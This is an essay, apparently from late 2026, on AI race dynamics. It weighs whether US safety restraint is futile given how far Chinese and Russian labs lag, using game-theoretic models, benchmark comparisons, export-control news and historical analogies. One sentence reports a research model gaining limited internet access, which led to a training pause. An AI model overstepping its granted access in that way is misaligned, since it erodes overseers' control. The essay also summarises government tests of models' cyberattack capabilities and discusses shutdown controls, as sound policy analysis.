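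2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the response.

The accord has no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

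Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that a few days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the Treasury secretary among its members. Either body, if it had the power to act when an audit finds problems, could make the accord more effective.

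### Why restraint by one lab achieves little

Even if an auditor tells a lab that its safeguards are weak, the lab still has a commercial reason to develop AI faster than its competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this incentive. Three labs start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and are working towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research. When they race, they use half and reach the goal in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff.

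The difference comes from what each lab gains and loses by waiting. Suppose a one-month delay by all three labs would reduce the total risk by *V*. A lab that delays alone reduces the risk by only *V*/3 and loses 2.75% of its expected payoff: 0.25% because the money arrives later, and 2.5% because a competitor is more likely to win the market. The lab will therefore wait only if *V*/3 is at least 2.75%, so *V* must be at least about 8.3%. If all three must wait together, none of them gains on the others, and a *V* of 0.25% is enough.

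In Gan's main scenario, racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The table shows that chance if one lab or all three cut the share of compute they use for capability research.

| Reduced research share | Other labs' share if only one lab cuts | Chance of catastrophe if one lab cuts | Chance if all three cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

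The first row is the common rule that leads to the 69-month timetable. A lab that adopted it alone would almost stop capability research, yet achieve only 27% of the risk reduction it would achieve if it applied to everyone. This supports Anthropic's argument that a pause by one company would accomplish little, although a fall in risk from 75% to 57% would still be a large benefit.

Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each lab could still choose its own research share. If the audits persuaded every lab to devote 25% of its compute to safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, but the labs would also raise their capability research share from 50% to 75% and devote less to serving customers. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the chance would be 4%.

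The model's inputs are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of competition so that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research. The model is therefore not evidence that real labs race this hard. If racing carried a 25% risk instead, the common rule would lower it to about 4%, a much smaller but still substantial benefit.

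The model also leaves out foreign competitors. A law binding every American lab would work like Gan's common rule only if no Chinese lab were close enough to compete. Otherwise, the American labs together would be in the position of the single lab that slows down while others carry on.

### Law, will and foreign competition

Two pauses at OpenAI show that labs can technically stop work if they choose to. In August 2026 the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Brockman signed the accord during the second pause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a central system that can now cut off a job's model output within 35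 seconds of an order to halt. Both pauses were short and voluntary, so they don't show that a company would accept a long one or that a government could check it.

Congress could give the government the power to order a halt. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), an article in the magazine Reason, objects that the bill would cover existing systems. It also reports that Casar's priority for the next Congress is a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Even the narrower ban would be hard to define, since Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code.

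Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that this made strong AI legislation much more likely, but noted that Trump would still have to sign it. If he vetoed it, supporters would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. The full ban is therefore unlikely to become law while Trump is president, unless he changes his mind or many Republicans vote against him. A law requiring the audits that the companies have already promised has a better chance.

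The main obstacle has been a lack of political will, rather than public opinion or, in the long run, law. In May, Trump cited the American lead as his reason for holding back. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that 55% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September said it would be good to slow AI development. Congress could require approval for frontier models, as it already does for new medicines and aircraft.

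That explanation is weak for modest rules, where the obstacle is a lack of political will. Publishing the testing framework would not slow any lab, and penalties for ignoring an audit would cost a company little if it kept its promises. If Alexander's estimate is roughly right, tests and audits would shorten the United States' lead by only days.

Gan's common rule would mean a long slowdown, adding more than four years, and no American law could make Chinese labs wait. Washington could still impose such a rule at home, but whether acting alone would be wise depends on how soon a Chinese lab could catch up.

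## How far behind China and Russia are

Most of the careful estimates from 2026 put China's best released models four to eight months behind America's. China's chip industry, by contrast, is years behind. Russia's own models were probably about a year behind in late 2025, and the gap is likely to grow because Russia has so little compute.

### Estimates in months

Chinese AI models lagged American ones by an average of seven months from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's index of capability, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). For each day, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model available and calculated how long it had been since the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag reached 14 months in May 2024, just as a Chinese model overtook GPT-4, and never fell below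 four months.

The lag drops when a Chinese lab releases a better model, then grows by a day every day until the next one. An estimate for the day of a release is therefore usually lower than the average over a year.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests and uses the results to compare models on one scale. It assumes that a model with ability *θ* has a probability of 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)) of solving a task with difficulty *δ*, so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

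DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. The company's own results suggested that it was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. Some of CAISI's results show where the difference comes from:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond: science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
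| SWE-Bench Verified: repairing software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond: hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2: abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |

DeepSeek's model came close on the first two tests, whose questions are public. It did much worse on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, and on a version of ARC-AGI-2 that few outsiders have seen. One possible reason is that developers can tune a model to do well on public tests. Epoch AI has also noticed that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. Another possible reason is that the private tests involve harder kinds of work.

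CAISI is part of a government that wants to be ahead of China, so its choice of tests deserves some suspicion. But it chose them before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, so it probably set the model up properly.

The lag seems to have shrunk in the first half of 2026. Z.AI, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, then six months old, and similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar view of hacking. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes its finding that recent open-weight models performed like closed ones from four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

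Estimates of China's lag depend on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones between January and May 2026, which is nearly the same as comparing China with America because Chinese labs publish the parameters of most of their leading models. It found a lag of four months, counting an open model as having caught up unless the closed one was clearly better after allowing for measurement error. The lag was six months when the open model had to have the higher score.

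Converting the gap from points into months gives a slightly higher figure of about seven months. The open models were eight points behind on average, and Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

### Why the percentages look smaller

China looks much closer when the gap is measured as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index 2026 put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on a leaderboard based on users' votes. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated a gap of 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the gap was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a state newspaper.

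A percentage gap on a voting leaderboard means very little, because these leaderboards use a scale like chess ratings, on which only the difference between two scores matters. The top models score around 1,500, so a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, which means that users prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every score would reduce the gap to 1.6% without changing users' preferences.

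On CAISI's similar scale, GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which means its odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. Both results can be right, because many people ask chatbots for things that either model does well, while CAISI's tests include tasks that are hard even for the best models.

The voting leaderboard shows a close contest, and it is quite a good guide to the risk of American companies losing customers. Results on the hard tasks matter more to anyone worried about superintelligence or cyberattacks.

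### Kimi K3

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 persuaded some people that China had caught up. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. It also beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a contest to design web pages and other interfaces, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

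Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China was six to eight months behind the US. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 had come out 37 days before Kimi K3, so the lag could look like a matter of weeks.

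Government testers were less impressed with Kimi K3's hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In one, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best American models did so 20 times on average.

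In the other test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It could complete the attack, but much less reliably than the two most capable American models, succeeding once in ten attempts while they succeeded six and seven times.

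Kimi K3 may be unusually weak at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation could be the reason. American models often refuse to write attacks, so a lab that trains on their answers would have few good examples to learn from.

In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that the model was at least four months behind overall, with a best guess of six. One reason for caution was that Moonshot ran every benchmark at maximum effort, where the model typically writes much more before answering than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol do in similar tests. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to the Commerce Department that Chinese models were "potentially only 3-6 months behind".

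| Source | Models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Best Chinese model each day | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Best open-weight model each day | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| UK AISI, July 2026, quoted by Clark | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months in hacking |
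| thezvi, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | At least 4 months, probably 6 |

About six months is a fair summary of how far China's labs were behind American labs in mid-2026. American labs have since released stronger models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so China's labs have had to keep improving just to stay six months behind.

### Models that nobody outside has tested

All these figures compare publicly released models, and American labs hold back some of their best ones. Anthropic's partners had Claude Mythos Preview three months before Kimi K3 came out. If Mythos Preview was already the better model, Kimi K3 was at least three months behind, though a comparison of public releases might show a gap of five weeks.

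Chinese labs have unreleased models too, but they probably hold back less. They publish most of their leading models, partly to win users from richer American competitors. The true lag is therefore likely to be longer than the lag between released models. It is hard to say how much longer, since a lab with a much better private model has good reasons not to describe it.

Because American labs keep their newest models secret, Chinese labs are further behind than the public figures suggest, so a government considering a slowdown may have more time. But if the government lets American labs keep training while delaying their releases, outsiders will think the gap is closing when it isn't, and may demand that the slowdown end.

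### What keeps China behind

China's main handicap is compute. In October 2022 Washington began requiring licences to sell China the best AI chips or the machines that make them. Nvidia designed slower chips for the Chinese market, and in 2023 Washington restricted those too. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, an even weaker chip, but it reversed that decision in July. In January 2026 it allowed sales of the much stronger H200.

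China cannot yet close the computing gap with its own chips. Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published on 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips do less computing than Nvidia's for the same energy.

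A single Chinese lab can still do a large training run despite the national chip shortage, but Chinese labs have less compute left for experiments and for serving customers. The US has a compute advantage of 5 to 14 times, yet Chinese models are not as far behind as they would be if capability depended on compute alone.

They are closer because they get more out of each operation. Epoch AI's data include estimates of how many operations developers used to train some of these models:

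| Model | Released | Index score | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 147.4 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 145.6 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 after less than six months, using about an eleventh of the compute. Better training methods explain some of the difference in compute. MIRI's researchers used an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall to a third each year. Over that time, this would account for a factor of about 1.7, leaving a factor of nearly seven unexplained.

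Some of the remainder may be error, since Epoch AI labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative. Some may come from tuning for public benchmarks. But some must come from skill, and some from what Moonshot could learn from earlier models, since a follower doesn't have to repeat the leader's failed experiments.

### How Chinese labs close the gap

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into two parts. One part is homegrown and rests on China's own compute, talent and data. The other comes from the United States: smuggled chips, distillation, training tasks that Chinese labs buy from American suppliers, espionage, researchers who return home, and help from American models in doing the work. They point out that a slowdown in America would affect the two parts differently.

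Epoch AI estimates that smuggling supplies about a third of the hardware. Smuggling cases are slow to resolve. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats are seeking records on whether officials mishandled an investigation in Singapore into the diversion of Nvidia chips.

Renting chips is easier, and until November 2026 it was mostly legal. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia (cited in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

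Research papers also help Chinese labs, though American labs now publish less about their best models. Chinese labs publish a good deal themselves, so they can also learn from one another, and the US government has no obvious way to stop that.

### How much distillation explains

With distillation, a developer doesn't have to find or write good examples. It works especially well for long tasks, such as repairing a large program, where the stronger model's answer shows every step.

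Copying another model's answers can't replace the rest of training. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic traced to three Chinese labs contained 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), they would total 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on nearly 15 trillion, more than 400 times as many. A lab first needs a capable model of its own, which takes chips, and can then use copied answers to improve it. This fits thezvi's judgement that Kimi K3 was closer to the frontier in the later stages of training than in the first and largest one.

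On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts thought distillation only partly explained the narrowing gap. Chinese labs have also had to become efficient because they have fewer chips.

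In November Reuters reported, after reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, that Chinese organisations were using increasingly sophisticated methods of distillation, which means training models on the output of other models, in this case American ones (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July.

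Distillation is a standard technique in the sense that companies often use it to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. That doesn't settle whether they may distil the models of a competitor that forbids it, or show how much China gains from doing so. The American official had a reason to play up copying, and people close to Chinese developers had a reason to play it down.

Distillation became harder in late 2026, which gave some evidence of how much Chinese labs depend on it. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November. It missed that date partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, one person familiar with the matter told Reuters (via The Business Times). Z.AI still hoped at that point to finish by the end of the year, which would mean a delay of weeks. This is one anonymous account of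 one model, but it suggests that distillation is helpful to a leading Chinese lab but not essential.

### The squeeze of November 2026

The US government restricted access to rented chips at about the same time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2026), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, announced the rule on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. The House had voted in January to close the rental loophole, and the rule closed much of it without a new law.

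Data centres that use advanced American chips now need a licence to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the chips could end up in China. American-owned buyers in those five countries are exempt if the seller reports the deal.

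Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Z.AI's GLM-5.5 could slip into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In Asia, data centres were already looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and The Business Times noted that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip had fallen by 7% since the end of October, from $7.72 an hour to $7.19. (Rental prices can fall for other reasons too.)

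Releasing models less often would put Moonshot further behind on average, even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. Suppose each one is six months behind on the day it comes out. With a release every six months, Moonshot's lag grows to 12 months before the next release and averages nine. With a release every 12 months, the lag grows to 18 months and averages 12, three months more.

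China's overall lag would grow less than Moonshot's if other Chinese labs released strong models in between. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. The other leading Chinese labs would have to slow down about as much as Moonshot expects to for the national lag to grow from six months to nine.

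The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the companies as facing trouble getting both chips and access to American models. That may be right, but people made similar predictions after the first export controls in 2022, and China's lag later shrank. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs as well as models three or four times its size. If the claim is true, Chinese companies will again respond to losing chips partly by building models that need fewer of them.

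The controls might also change. Washington has reversed its policy on chips twice since April 2025, and a new rule will have opponents because it costs Nvidia and its customers in five countries money. Anyone planning a slowdown around a nine-month lag would need the rule to stay in place throughout.

### Russia

Russia's two main AI developers are Sber, the country's largest bank, and Yandex, its largest search company. In November 2025 Sber released a preview of GigaChat 3 Ultra, an open-weight model with 702 billion parameters. Sber said it trained the model from scratch, though the design is very close to the one DeepSeek published for V3 in December 2024.

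Yandex has saved compute by building on a Chinese model. It trained its small YandexGPT 5 Lite from scratch, but started the larger YandexGPT 5 Pro, announced in February 2025, from the parameters of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The Russian bank T-Bank also built its T-pro 2.0 on a Qwen model.

Russia's lag is harder to measure because CAISI's published comparisons cover only American and Chinese models. Yandex's model came out five months after the Chinese model it was built on. Adding China's average lag of seven months would put it about a year behind the American frontier. Sber's model uses DeepSeek's design. If it was about as good as DeepSeek's V3.1, which scores 138.5 on Epoch AI's index, it was 11 months behind at release, since OpenAI's o1 had passed that score in December 2024. Both estimates are rough, and the second may understate Sber's lag, because using DeepSeek's design doesn't guarantee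 the same results.

Hardware is a much bigger problem for Russia. In 2021 Yandex had three supercomputers with about 3,800 of Nvidia's A100 chips between them, and Sber had one with more than 700. Together these had roughly the computing power of 1,400 H100s. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced chips to the whole country. The United States also imposed full blocking sanctions on Sber that April.

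Some chips still reach Russia. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers, worth about $300 million, to Russia in five months. Each server can hold eight chips roughly comparable to the H100, so together they could hold nearly 8,900. Adding Russia's older machines brings its total to the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s, compared with about two million in China.

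If Sber and Yandex had all of those chips in one place and used them at 40% of their top speed, a training run the size of GPT-5's would take about six months, and one the size of Grok 4's would take nearly four years. Russia has probably obtained other, unreported chips, but even with three times as many, it would need more than a year to match the Grok 4 run, which xAI completed by July 2025.

Russian companies could try renting chips abroad instead, but November's rule also covers data centres that serve them, according to V³ Aware's *Trump administration issues end-user ID rule for overseas data centers*. Russian companies could use Chinese data centres, though China's own labs are short of chips.

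It is therefore fair to say that Russia is years behind in training frontier models, but it can also use published Chinese models, and for anything those models can do, it is no further behind than China. Storing Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters at half a byte each takes 1.4 terabytes, which fits in the memory of three servers with eight H100s each. The Russian army, Sber or a criminal gang could run it on hardware that Russia already has.

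## Whether a state that lags would still try to overtake

The objection's third premise is that China and Russia would press ahead whatever the West did. Both would probably keep building AI. But the objection also requires that they try to overtake the West, because a rival that caught up with a halted leader and then stopped would not take the lead. The evidence that either country would try to overtake is weaker.

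### When a follower gives up

Economists have studied a similar decision in patent races, where the first company to make an invention takes the whole reward. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), showed that even a tiny head start can make a rival give up. In their simplest model, a firm's chance of making the discovery grows with the time it has spent on research, and the patent is worth enough to pay for one firm's research but not two firms'. The follower could still get lucky, but it can never become the favourite, because the leader gains experience just as fast. If both kept going, the leader would at some point have enough experience to make staying in the race worthwhile, while the follower would still expect a loss and have to quit. The follower foresees this, so it drops out at the start.

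A follower has a reason to stay in the race if it might leapfrog the leader. It can do so if research has stages, because it may make a breakthrough while the leader is stuck on an earlier step, or if the leader learns of its progress too late to respond. In such races, firms compete hard when they are nearly level, and the follower drops out when it is far behind. AI research has both features, since new methods such as reasoning models open new stages and labs keep their best models secret. China is only months behind, so it has some reason to compete for first place. Russia has very little, because it lacks the chips to exploit a breakthrough.

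*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) found that the leader in its main model tries harder than the follower, and that efforts increase as the gap narrows. If competition in AI works the same way, an American slowdown that let China close in might make China try harder.

But a country that comes second in AI still has AI it can use, whereas the loser of a patent race gets nothing. Under a simple rule that allows for this, a follower should continue if *pW* + *S* > *C*, where *p* is its chance of overtaking, *W* is the prize for overtaking, *S* is the value of being a close second and *C* is the cost of staying in the race. The table uses invented values, with a prize of 100 and a cost of 15.

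| Follower | Chance of overtaking | Value of second place | Expected benefit | Continues? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company in a patent race, far behind | 10% | 0 | 10 | No |
| Company in a patent race, close behind | 20% | 0 | 20 | Yes |
| State with no chance, but much to gain from second place | 0% | 20 | 20 | Yes |
| State with no chance and little to gain | 0% | 5 | 5 | No |

A state can rationally keep developing AI even with no hope of taking the lead, because a model six months behind the frontier can still run factories, write software and help an army. A follower can also spend little, as Moonshot has shown, because it can learn from models that already exist.

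Once a follower catches up with the leader, it has nobody left to copy and has to pay for its own discoveries. A state that was competing only for the benefits of second place might not think that worth the money.

### When racers cut corners on safety

A follower that does want to overtake can speed up by taking less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade-off. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

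A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds one, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, when the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader is ahead in capability by *Δ* and has a safety level of *s*, and enmity is *e*. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, so winning is worth about *s* − *Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower will hold back only if *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *Δ*, which means that *s* can be no higher than *Δ*/*e*. With a lead of 0.2, that limit is 40% if enmity is 0.5 and 20% if enmity is 1.

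This result supports Amodei's view that a longer lead allows more caution. It also shows how his plan could fail, because doubling the lead achieves nothing if it also doubles the enmity. Chip controls might well increase both the lead and the enmity to some degree.

Disaster is much more likely in the model when enmity is high. If two teams know each other's capabilities, which are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the probability of disaster is 67% with an enmity of 1 and 42% with an enmity of 0.5. With five teams and an enmity of 1, it is 83%. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that knows its rival is close has more reason to cut corners. However, each team chooses its level of safety only once, so it can't respond if a rival slows down.

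*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave when they can respond to each other. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between a safe option that moved them one step forward and an unsafe one that moved them one and a half. The unsafe option also paid more immediately, but it increased the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

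Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that cautious people would play more safely than others. The data supported neither prediction. Looking for other patterns, they found that the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Being behind mattered less than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen the safe option, each step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis ignored players' first choices. When a player had just chosen the unsafe option and the opponent the safe one, a larger lead slightly raised the odds that the player would choose unsafely again.

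The experiment therefore supports the claim that people copy a reckless rival more strongly than the claim that falling behind makes them reckless. It is weak evidence for both claims when applied to governments, because the volunteers risked only their own small winnings, whereas a state that lost control of its AI could endanger everyone.

### Whether danger stops a race

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop AI and can slow down or stop at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, more slowly than AI can. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of what safety research can handle, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh, both economists, think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

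The simplest version has a constant risk of disaster whenever AI is ahead of safety. Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's profits by 20%, a year of full-speed development by its rival lowers them by 10%, and safety advances at half of full speed. A firm that races when it could have kept pace with safety gains half a year's extra development every year. That is worth 10% if it races alone, or 5% if both firms race. These gains are also the model's two thresholds for the annual risk of disaster:

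| Annual risk while AI is ahead of safety | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing only |
| 5–10% | Racing or pacing, depending on what each firm expects of the other |
| Above 10% | Pacing, because a leader would gain by slowing down even if its rival did not |

Even when pacing lasts, only the leader waits, while the follower races until it has caught up. The follower's progress adds no danger in the model because the risk depends on the most advanced system in existence. Applied to countries, this means that China would continue at full speed while the United States waited. It would stop only when the two were level, and only if its leaders thought that going further was dangerous enough. The premise that China would press ahead would therefore be right while it was behind, but possibly wrong once it had caught up.

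The leader also has to slow down early enough. If AI is already far ahead of safety, the leader loses so much by waiting for safety to catch up that it prefers to keep racing.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about danger, finding that the prospect of a shared catastrophe, however large, does not deter racers. As in the prisoner's dilemma, racing makes sense for a government that expects its rival to go ahead anyway, since holding back alone would not prevent the disaster. But a country alone at the frontier can reduce the danger by slowing down. The fatalistic argument is strongest when two rivals are nearly level and each is sure that the other will never stop.

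Fudenberg and Koh examined that kind of distrust in an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026). In their model, stopping is permanent, and each firm suspects that its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. If trust is low enough, the firms always race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. The premise that rivals will press ahead could therefore be self-fulfilling, because if Washington and Beijing were each convinced that the other would never stop, both might continue a race that neither wanted.

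### What lagging states have done

The Soviet atomic bomb is the best historical support for the objection. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, and two weeks later Stalin put Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, in charge of a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, although in July the CIA had thought mid-1953 the most likely date. The bomb was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs had described to Soviet intelligence.

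Stalin could benefit from nuclear weapons without overtaking the United States. Even a few bombs would make an attack on the Soviet Union much more dangerous, so second place was worth nearly any sacrifice. The Soviet Union did eventually overtake the United States, at least in number of warheads, by the late 1970s. That took about three decades, while the Americans kept building.

Biological weapons are a closer parallel to Western restraint. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but provided for no inspections. It then greatly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that it founded soon after signing. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat,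 later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed that the Americans had stopped.

This shows that a rival may ignore restraint it can't verify, and may even treat it as a trick. But Nixon's decision was not necessarily a mistake. The United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and the best-known victims of the Soviet programme were the more than 60 Soviet citizens killed by an anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Restraint in AI would be riskier if a rival's secret programme could produce a decisive advantage rather than just another way to kill people.

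The Soviet Union, by contrast, eventually gave up trying to land people on the moon after the United States had done it. President Kennedy committed the United States to a landing in 1961, but the Soviet leadership did not formally approve one of its own until 1964. Its N1 moon rocket failed in all four test launches, two of which took place after Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. The Soviet Union abandoned the rocket in the mid-1970s and concentrated on space stations. The main prize had been the prestige of landing first, so a later landing offered little.

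Several countries have also given up nuclear weapons projects. Sweden dropped its plans in the 1960s. South Korea and Taiwan gave theirs up in the 1970s and 1980s under pressure from the United States, which both relied on for defence. Brazil and Argentina, regional rivals, agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear facilities.

How much a state gains by coming second explains these decisions better than how far behind it is. The Soviet Union kept working on the bomb despite being years behind, because having some bombs was far better than having none. South Korea could do without them because it had a nuclear-armed ally. China and Russia have no such ally in AI, and second place is worth a lot, so the Soviet bomb program is a better guide than the moon landing to whether they would keep building. Brazil and Argentina are the most encouraging example for a mutual limit, but neither had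 yet built a bomb, and a nuclear plant is easier to inspect than a training run.

### What China is trying to do

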